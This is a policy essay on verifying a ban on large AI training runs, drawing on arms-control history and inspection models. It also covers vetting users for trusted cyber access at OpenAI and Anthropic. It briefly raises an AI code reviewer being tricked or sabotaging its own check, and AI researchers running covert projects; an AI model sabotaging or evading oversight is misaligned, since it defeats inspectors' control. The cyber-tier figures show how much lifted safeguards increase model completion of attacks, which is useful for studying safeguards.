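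The same choice arises with AI. If an agreement allows large training runs for peaceful ends, an inspector who finds one must work out whether the developer wants a medical model or a hacking tool, and the same run may produce both. If only an international laboratory may do such runs, any other large run is a violation. The MIRI draft takes a similar approach, although it bans the runs instead of reserving them for a laboratory. But hardly any private company had a nuclear business to lose in 1946, whereas an AI authority would have to take over or shut down work that companies already do and investors have paid for.

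#### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added a condition that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto, and it wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the controls were settled. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union let in foreign inspectors and gave up the chance to build a bomb.

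The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. A UN commission approved the American version in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail over the same question of who goes first. If the leading country kept its best models while the other opened its data centres to inspection, the trailing country would be accepting an inferior position before it had seen the leader keep any promise.

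### Which technologies states have managed to inspect

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 kinds of weapons technology to learn why states have controlled some and not others. They asked how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how integrated it is, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

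| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: treaties faced few technical obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: treaties relied on spying or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states accepted close inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no treaties |

The difficulty of verifying limits on a technology can change over time. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets stood on open pads, so analysts could tell them apart in satellite photographs. The two countries then agreed on missile limits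 without inspectors.

Satellites, by contrast, had come to serve ordinary military forces and commercial customers as well as spies by the late 1970s, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

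Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as satellites and cyber weapons, because the difference between a military AI system and a civilian one is hidden in its code, and both armies and companies are adopting AI for nearly everything. They suggest that states limit how others use such a technology instead of who has it, and accept that they can then respond only after the damage is done. The oral agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, on human involvement in military decisions, is a limit on use.

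Their argument is strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a ban on every training run above a certain size, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military or civilian. The 1946 consultants saw the same advantage in reserving the work. Inspectors could still expose secrets, since one data centre may hold a company's newest methods, its customers' files and a defence ministry's projects.

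### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Vaynman had earlier studied the problem of secrets with Andrew Coe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Their mathematical model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and attack.

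Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the condition that deters cheating is:

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitors detect the attempt. G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, k is what the attempt costs, and S is the value that a deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, because its rival withdraws the rewards of the deal if it catches the attempt or sees the finished weapon.

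Suppose S is 20, G is 60, k is 1 and the chance of success, λ, is 10%. The temptation is then 5, and monitors need to detect about 17% of attempts in each period to deter cheating. If λ doubles to 20%, the temptation rises to 11 and monitors need to detect about 44%. Suppose also that any monitoring good enough to detect more than 30% would reveal how to cripple the inspected state's defences. A deal is then possible when λ is 10% but not when it is 20%. Anything that lets a secret AI project succeed sooner, such as more efficient training, has the same effect as raising λ.

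The history that Coe and Vaynman examine fits this reasoning. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed the weaknesses of its forces. France feared Germany and would not accept limits on armies without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which their spies could watch being built.

In the model, some deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. Tools that report only violations would therefore help an AI agreement more than additional inspectors would. The model assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent state, but real monitors sometimes do, as later happened with Iraq.

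### How the IAEA inspects

A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the layout of each facility. The operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors compare these with their own counts and measurements. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras.

At most reactors, the fuel comes in whole assemblies that an inspector can count, though a cheat might swap in dummies or borrow real ones from another site for the day. Plants that handle powder or liquid are harder to inspect because the material has to be measured, and measurements have errors. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing without being detected.

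The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

Timing matters as much as quantity, since a perfect inspection is useless if it comes after the bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to convert each material into the metal parts of a weapon:

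| Material a state has diverted | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Inspectors should aim to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They can accept longer detection times in a country where the IAEA has concluded that nothing is hidden.

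The conversion times are cautious because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The quantities are less cautious. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

The agency also maps the technically plausible routes by which a state could get one significant quantity, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. It can therefore inspect friendly and suspected countries by the same method, and neither has to take the visit as an accusation.

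An AI inspectorate would need its own detection times, based on how long a forbidden training run takes. At the rate used earlier for the MIRI limits, 1,000 chips would reach the banned amount of training compute in about a month, and 10,000 would reach it in three days. Monthly visits might catch the smaller project but would miss the larger one, so large clusters would need continuous monitoring.

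They would also need it in the countries that nuclear inspectors watch least. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA covers only selected facilities, and the governments can withdraw material from its supervision. An AI agreement on those terms would leave out most of what it was meant to control, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

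### What hidden programmes taught inspectors

#### Iraq: check what the state did not declare

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked the material that states declared. Iraq declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors regularly found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them in.

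In 1993, the IAEA began to look for ways to verify that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must also report activities such as uranium mining, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It must admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and let them take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. States can decline to adopt the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. An AI agreement would repeat the mistake the protocol was meant to correct if inspectors monitored registered data centres thoroughly but never looked for unregistered ones.

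After the war, inspections in Iraq failed in the opposite way, because they did not convince the United States that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes. Iraq kept hiding most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had some reason to, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on him. American analysts knew how well Iraq had hidden its programmes before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons programme.

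#### Biopreparat: a lawful purpose as cover

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the 1970s that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Some of its tens of thousands of employees did make medicines, while others developed anthrax and plague as weapons.

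Western governments did not grasp the scale of this until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They had suspected a violation since 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts offered an explanation for each piece. Russia agreed in 1992 to a programme of mutual visits, which broke down within a few years in disputes over access to Russian military sites and American drug companies.

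A secret AI project could hide inside a company with a large legitimate business. The company's chips, staff and electricity bills would look normal, and it would give inspectors a plausible account of each workload. It would find an insider's testimony much harder to explain away.

#### The biological treaty still has no inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research, yet fail to catch a determined cheat.

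Some supporters thought this was an excuse, since even imperfect visits might have deterred some cheats. But the two complaints are consistent. Fermenters and germs have so many lawful uses that a brief visit proves little, and a visit thorough enough to prove more would also reveal a lot of unrelated information. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts no deal under these conditions.

Members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but the treaty still has no inspectorate. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work. Software could compare purchases, publications and shipping records faster than people can, but it would need governments to supply records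 they have so far refused to share.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a ban on AI research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check for forbidden AI research. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic with few resources. A few of the mechanisms prevent violations rather than detect them.

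| Target | Number | Available now, at least in part | Not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, interviews, intelligence work | Reliable lie detection |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Signed statements from several employees, resident auditors | AI code review that outsiders can trust |
| Declared chips | 5 | Filters that companies run on their own models | Proof to an outsider of what the chips ran |
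| Spread of models | 3 | Better security, limits on releasing weights | Security that stops leading state hackers |

#### Covert projects: whistleblowers

An engineer who works in a secret data centre needs a safe way to report it. Scher proposes setting up secure channels, including anonymous ones, and offering rewards and asylum for the engineer's family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Investigators could compare the engineer's report with other evidence, such as chip rentals and hiring. If that evidence supported the report, an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve a search of the building and its computers.

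Pasechnik and Saddam's son-in-law both revealed how much foreign governments had missed, so this mechanism has the best record of any on the list. But rewards can damage inspections. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran responded that the offer could turn IAEA monitors into American spies, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information. An AI agreement should at least bar its inspectors from collecting such rewards.

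#### Declared organisations: automated code review

Companies whose work is close to what the agreement forbids would register with the inspectorate. An AI system would read their code, experiment logs and research documents, and send inspectors only its findings, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. A human inspector would look further only when the system raised an alarm, so the company could keep most of its secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this sort of narrow disclosure makes a deal easier.

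Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system into passing forbidden work. The system might also fail to recognise a dangerous idea, or try to sabotage the check. Until engineers solve these problems, resident auditors are the best substitute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

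#### Declared chips: review of training methods

Suppose a team invents a better training method on a small secret cluster. It needs a much larger cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors monitor the large ones. Before each training run on a monitored cluster, the owner would submit the code. Reviewers, mostly automated, would check whether every relevant technique was already known when the agreement began. If they found a new one, they would stop the run and ask where it came from.

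This doesn't prevent the team from using its method on chips that nobody monitors. Inspectors also need to confirm that the chips ran the code they reviewed, and Scher lists this kind of verification among the mechanisms that need substantial research. It is the most important gap in the catalogue, because reviewing code before training is of little use if the owner can run different code.

#### The spread of models: keeping AI researchers in few hands

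The last group concerns models that can do AI research themselves. Testers would first identify these models. Developers would then keep the models' weights under strong security and not release them, and governments would back this with regulation. Scher also suggests preventing such models from being built, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on research tasks.

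Testers can't yet reliably determine the most a model can do, and company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state. The limit on code would also remove most of AI's usefulness to programmers, who are among its main users.

If these controls fail, the rest of the catalogue gets weaker too. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can now contribute to frontier AI, and a secret project has to recruit some of them and trust everyone it recruits. A project that used AI systems as its researchers would need chips but few people, so hardly anyone could inform on it. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for this reason.

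He also warns that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression. Software that monitors researchers' devices for forbidden experiments can also monitor them for criticism of the government.

### After suspicion arises

#### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right of the three weapons treaties. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or log off computers that have nothing to do with the accusation, which is called managed access.

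No member has ever used this right, as Scher notes. A government that demanded an inspection would have to reveal what it suspected and perhaps how it knew. If the inspectors found nothing, the government would look foolish and the suspect would look innocent. The government might also face a demand for inspection in return. Defenders of the procedure reply that the threat of inspection alone may deter cheating, which is possible but hard to test. An AI agreement could require a few inspections each year at randomly chosen sites, so that a visit would not always imply an accusation.

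#### Syria

Syria has tested both the nuclear and the chemical system. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. Syria cleared the ruins, and IAEA inspectors who visited the next year found traces of processed uranium. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

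In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria, under Russian pressure, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation shipped them out by the following summer, during a civil war. This was a major achievement, but Syria had not declared everything. Its forces used sarin again in 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigative team that had blamed them. The convention's members imposed a mild penalty in 2021, suspending Syria's voting rights.

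#### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors analysed samples in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two waste sites that could settle the matter. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the three months' notice ran out. The next year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

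That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and declared in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of the required notice ten years earlier. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors had caught the false declaration 14 years before the test, but the other members had no response that North Korea feared enough. An AI agreement with an easy exit would have the same weakness, since a violator could leave with its chips as soon as inspectors became suspicious.

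#### Iran

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times. On 12 June, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully on questions about nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

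*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), from the Iranian news site Tabnak, reproduces an IAEA report on what followed. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution on Iran's compliance.

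A second war began in February 2026. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but have seen none of the other facilities.

Just before the 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency does not know where this uranium is now, or the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

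The IAEA therefore can't conclude that Iran has kept its material in peaceful use. As Libnanews stresses, this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. In October, Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says that inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met.

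Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Grossi says that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its inspection agreement. He is right that a treaty is of little use if a suspect can suspend inspections at will. But military action has followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, and other governments will remember that when someone asks them to open their data centres to inspectors.

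### What members could do about an AI violator

The right response depends on who broke the rule. If a company trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge, the government can keep its side of the agreement by stopping the run, seizing the chips and prosecuting. If the government ordered the work, or learned of it and did nothing, the state itself has violated the agreement. An agreement could therefore give a government a few days to explain a suspicious cluster and freeze its use while inspectors visit. A refusal would itself count as a violation, so nobody would have to prove what was inside the cluster.

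#### Sanctions

The most useful sanction would be to stop supplying the violator with chips, spare parts and rented computing. This could begin quickly and would harm ordinary people less than a trade ban. But the violator could still use the chips it already had, which might be enough to finish the project, so the sanction would work better against a programme that needs years than one that needs weeks.

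Broader sanctions have a mixed record. Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks helped persuade it to accept the 2015 agreement limiting its uranium enrichment, but North Korea has endured sanctions for two decades and kept its nuclear weapons. The Security Council is also a poor place to decide on sanctions over AI, because the United States and China can each veto them. Each could also veto them in the MIRI draft's Executive Council.

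Baruch wanted to remove the veto for this reason. The 2015 agreement with Iran included a milder solution called snapback. If any other participant complained, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. The procedure got around the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but both countries refused to recognise the result, and it could not make them apply the sanctions. An AI agreement could use snapback to cut off chip supplies, where it would have a better chance of working because a few supplier countries can enforce a cut-off by themselves.

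#### States that never joined

A state outside the agreement is not bound by it. Members can withhold chips and offer computing power as a reward for joining, as the MIRI draft proposes, but they have much less right to use force. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is not an armed attack. A government that believed the run could lead to human extinction might use force anyway, but it would need to persuade others that the danger was real and close, and experts disagree about both.

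#### Sabotage and force

Sabotage can delay a project without a war, but it may not stop it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's program for some time, but it also spread to computers around the world, and Iran soon had more centrifuges than before.

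Air strikes have had varied results. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981, responded with a larger and more secret programme, though historians disagree about how long the attack delayed Iraq. In Iran, the strikes damaged the enrichment plants and caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium.

An attack on an AI project could destroy its chips, but a copy of the weights may be in another building or country. The project's managers would probably divide their remaining chips among smaller sites, which are harder to find. Attackers could also hit the wrong target, since a data centre that runs hospital records looks much like one that trains a forbidden model. Governments can even be wrong about whether a programme exists, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that had ended years earlier.

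Secret sabotage also creates a risk of false blame. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips, software errors and power cuts. A government that expected sabotage might take such a failure for an attack and retaliate. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help if officials used it to ask before they acted and the other side could prove its denial.

A nuclear-armed state that strikes another's data centre risks a war far worse than most violations. Members could instead agree in advance that a serious violation by one great power would release the others from their limits. This is the usual remedy in arms treaties, and it gives a government that values the agreement a good reason not to cheat. But it is a poor remedy for anyone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence, because it would restart the race.

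## Vetting people and organisations

Inspecting data centres doesn't stop someone from opening an account with an AI company and asking for help breaking into a power station. If the company refuses everyone who asks, it also turns away the engineers who protect power stations. Some companies therefore offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public can't use. Chip exporters and cloud companies also have to decide which customers are legitimate.

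### Five questions to ask an applicant

A reviewer can work through five questions, starting with the easiest to answer. Suppose a small security firm in Lisbon applies for a model that can attack industrial control software. The firm says an electricity company has hired it to test the company's defences.

1. Who is asking? The firm's representative can show a passport and take a live photograph, and the reviewer can look up the firm in the company register. This establishes that the person and the firm exist. It reveals nothing about their intentions, since most criminals have genuine passports, and the representative may be lending her name to someone else.
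2. Who controls them? The reviewer looks for the firm's owners, funders and parent company. Ownership rules often cover only people with more than 25%, so five partners with 20% each can escape notice. Some ownership records have also become harder to get. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to them in 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new reporting duty in 2025. Even a complete record leaves out control through debts, threats or family ties.
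3. What will they do? The reviewer can read the contract, then call the electricity company on a number that did not come from the applicant. The request should also fit the job, just as a factory's stock of phosgene should fit its output of foam. A firm that only reviews code has no need to take over a live network. Such evidence can confirm the stated purpose but can't rule out another one. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, really did make medicines.
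4. Can they keep the capability secure? Evidence includes login methods, control over staff laptops, independent audits and past break-ins. An audit describes the systems that the firm chose to include, on the dates when the auditor looked. It can't show that no employee will ever sell access.
5. Does later use match the stated purpose? The supplier can compare its logs with the application. If the Lisbon firm starts probing a hospital in another country, someone should call. But logs don't show what a user does with an answer after copying it elsewhere, and a patient attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. If the supplier has handed over the model's weights, it has no logs at all.

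Checking an applicant's identity, ownership and purpose helps a reviewer spot criminals. Security practices matter even for honest applicants, because good intentions alone don't make an applicant legitimate. Only later use can reveal that an applicant lied or changed its mind, so approval should be easy to withdraw.

### Dangerous germs: the Select Agent Program

The United States has vetted individual scientists for access to dangerous germs for more than two decades. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers about 60 germs and toxins, including anthrax, the Ebola virus and botulinum toxin. A laboratory that wants to hold one of them goes through these steps:

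1. It registers, names an official who is responsible for compliance, and lists the agents, the rooms, the people and the planned work. Registration lasts up to three years.
2. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of everyone who will have access, and of the owners of private laboratories. It takes fingerprints and searches government databases for grounds that the law sets out, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected links to terrorism.
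3. Inspectors check the building, the locks, the safety procedures and the records. They return during the registration period and can arrive unannounced.
4. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability and watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The government added this step in 2012, after the FBI had blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist with authorised access.

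The programme is small. Its annual reports for the early 2020s show roughly 230 registered organisations, down from almost 300 in 2015. In the programme's early years, the FBI excluded fewer than 1% of the people it assessed. Most unsuitable people presumably never applied, because their employers would have had to nominate them.

The safety record looks good, though it is hard to know how much of that is due to vetting. Richard Henkel and colleagues reviewed 727 reports of possible theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010. They found 11 infections among laboratory workers and one confirmed loss, but no confirmed theft. The checks may have deterred thieves, or perhaps hardly anyone tried. Inventories can't rule out theft, because a thief could take a droplet and grow more, leaving every vial in the freezer. Model weights can likewise be copied without the original going missing.

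The rules also seem to have slowed research. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that anthrax research output fell from about 17 papers per million dollars of funding to about 3 after the rules tightened. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because funding grew faster than laboratories could expand after the 2001 attacks.

An AI company could copy the inspections and the separate approval of each person, but not easily the FBI check, which depends on police and intelligence records that a private company can't search. The programme would also be hard to run for hundreds of thousands of users.

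### Bank customers: more checks for riskier people

Banks vet customers at that scale. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. A bank must identify its customer, find out who ultimately owns or controls a company, understand what the account is for, and keep monitoring the transactions. These duties cover every question in the list above except the one about security, which matters less because the bank keeps custody of the money.

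The depth of the check depends on the risk:

| Tier | Typical customer | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | A pensioner with a basic account and low limits | Confirms identity, with lighter monitoring |
| Standard | Most people and businesses | Asks about identity, owners and purpose, and monitors transactions |
| Enhanced | A foreign politician, or a company with obscure owners | Also asks where the money came from, gets a senior manager's approval and monitors closely |

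This reserves effort for the customers who could do the most harm, but the system is still expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has an interest in a high estimate, estimated that it cost financial institutions worldwide about $206 billion in 2023. American institutions filed some 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023. The results look small by comparison. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. That figure leaves out crimes the checks deterred, which nobody can count.

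Regulators can fine a bank heavily for accepting a criminal, but the bank usually loses little by refusing an honest customer. Many banks have therefore closed the accounts of whole groups, such as companies that send migrants' wages to Somalia, instead of examining each company. An AI company will also be tempted to refuse whole groups if it gets into trouble only for accepting the wrong customers.

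### Cloud companies and large compute customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying bank-style checks to cloud computing in 2023. Companies that rent out AI chips would identify customers whose use passed a high threshold, find out who owned them and report suspicious cases to the government. Unlike a chip exporter, a cloud company could cut off a customer's service if it later learned something alarming.

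A high compute threshold for vetting would affect few customers. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $140 million. A cloud company with a contract that large can afford to find out who the customer is.

The US Commerce Department proposed a wider rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign. The rule drew on two presidential orders, and the department hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 serves part of the same purpose, but it applies mainly to Chinese customers, so an American criminal who rents American chips can largely ignore it.

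Even a thorough check by a cloud company would reveal little about what a customer is using its chips for. The company can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it usually can't see the data or code without breaking its promise of confidentiality. A customer could also get around the check by renting from several companies at once.

### Trusted access to AI models

The two largest programmes for vetting AI users concern computer security. OpenAI and Anthropic each block many hacking requests from ordinary users but lift some of the blocks for people who can show they need the help.

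#### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, starting with automated identity checks for individuals, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* recounts. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak. OpenAI offers two tiers above ordinary access:

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
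|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Secure coding, code review and patching, with normal model safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work such as malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models, for authorised security testing |

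GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires another approval on top of Daybreak Red. Customers may use either tier only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their own customers.

OpenAI requires individuals to pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. The key makes it harder for a thief with a stolen password to take over a trustworthy user's account. Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security skills and planned work.

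OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers get through Red, completed 95.0%. So for requests like these, Blue adds almost nothing, and nearly all the risk depends on whom OpenAI lets into Red. It makes sense that OpenAI no longer takes individual applications for Red. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

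#### Anthropic

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program reduced the blocks on other models for vetted security teams. In a post of 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company announced a new version of the program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

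| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
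| US government role | None stated | None stated | Helps review every applicant |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they do.

Red Team applicants have to prove more. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently found. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

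Anthropic has weaker evidence about applicants' security because they mostly attest to their own controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks on staff and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces a few of the rules. For example, if an organisation that connects through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit.

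Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can check later use. Some security firms will dislike this, since their conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network. Organisations already exempt from retention for Anthropic's most capable models can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic also plans a system that will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control.

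Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten simulated multistage attacks. It made five attempts at each attack, or 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results for three levels of access:

| Access | Trials that the safeguards interrupted | Trials that the model completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
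| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards, the condition that represents Specialized Access. This is practically the same as the 68% for Red Team Access.

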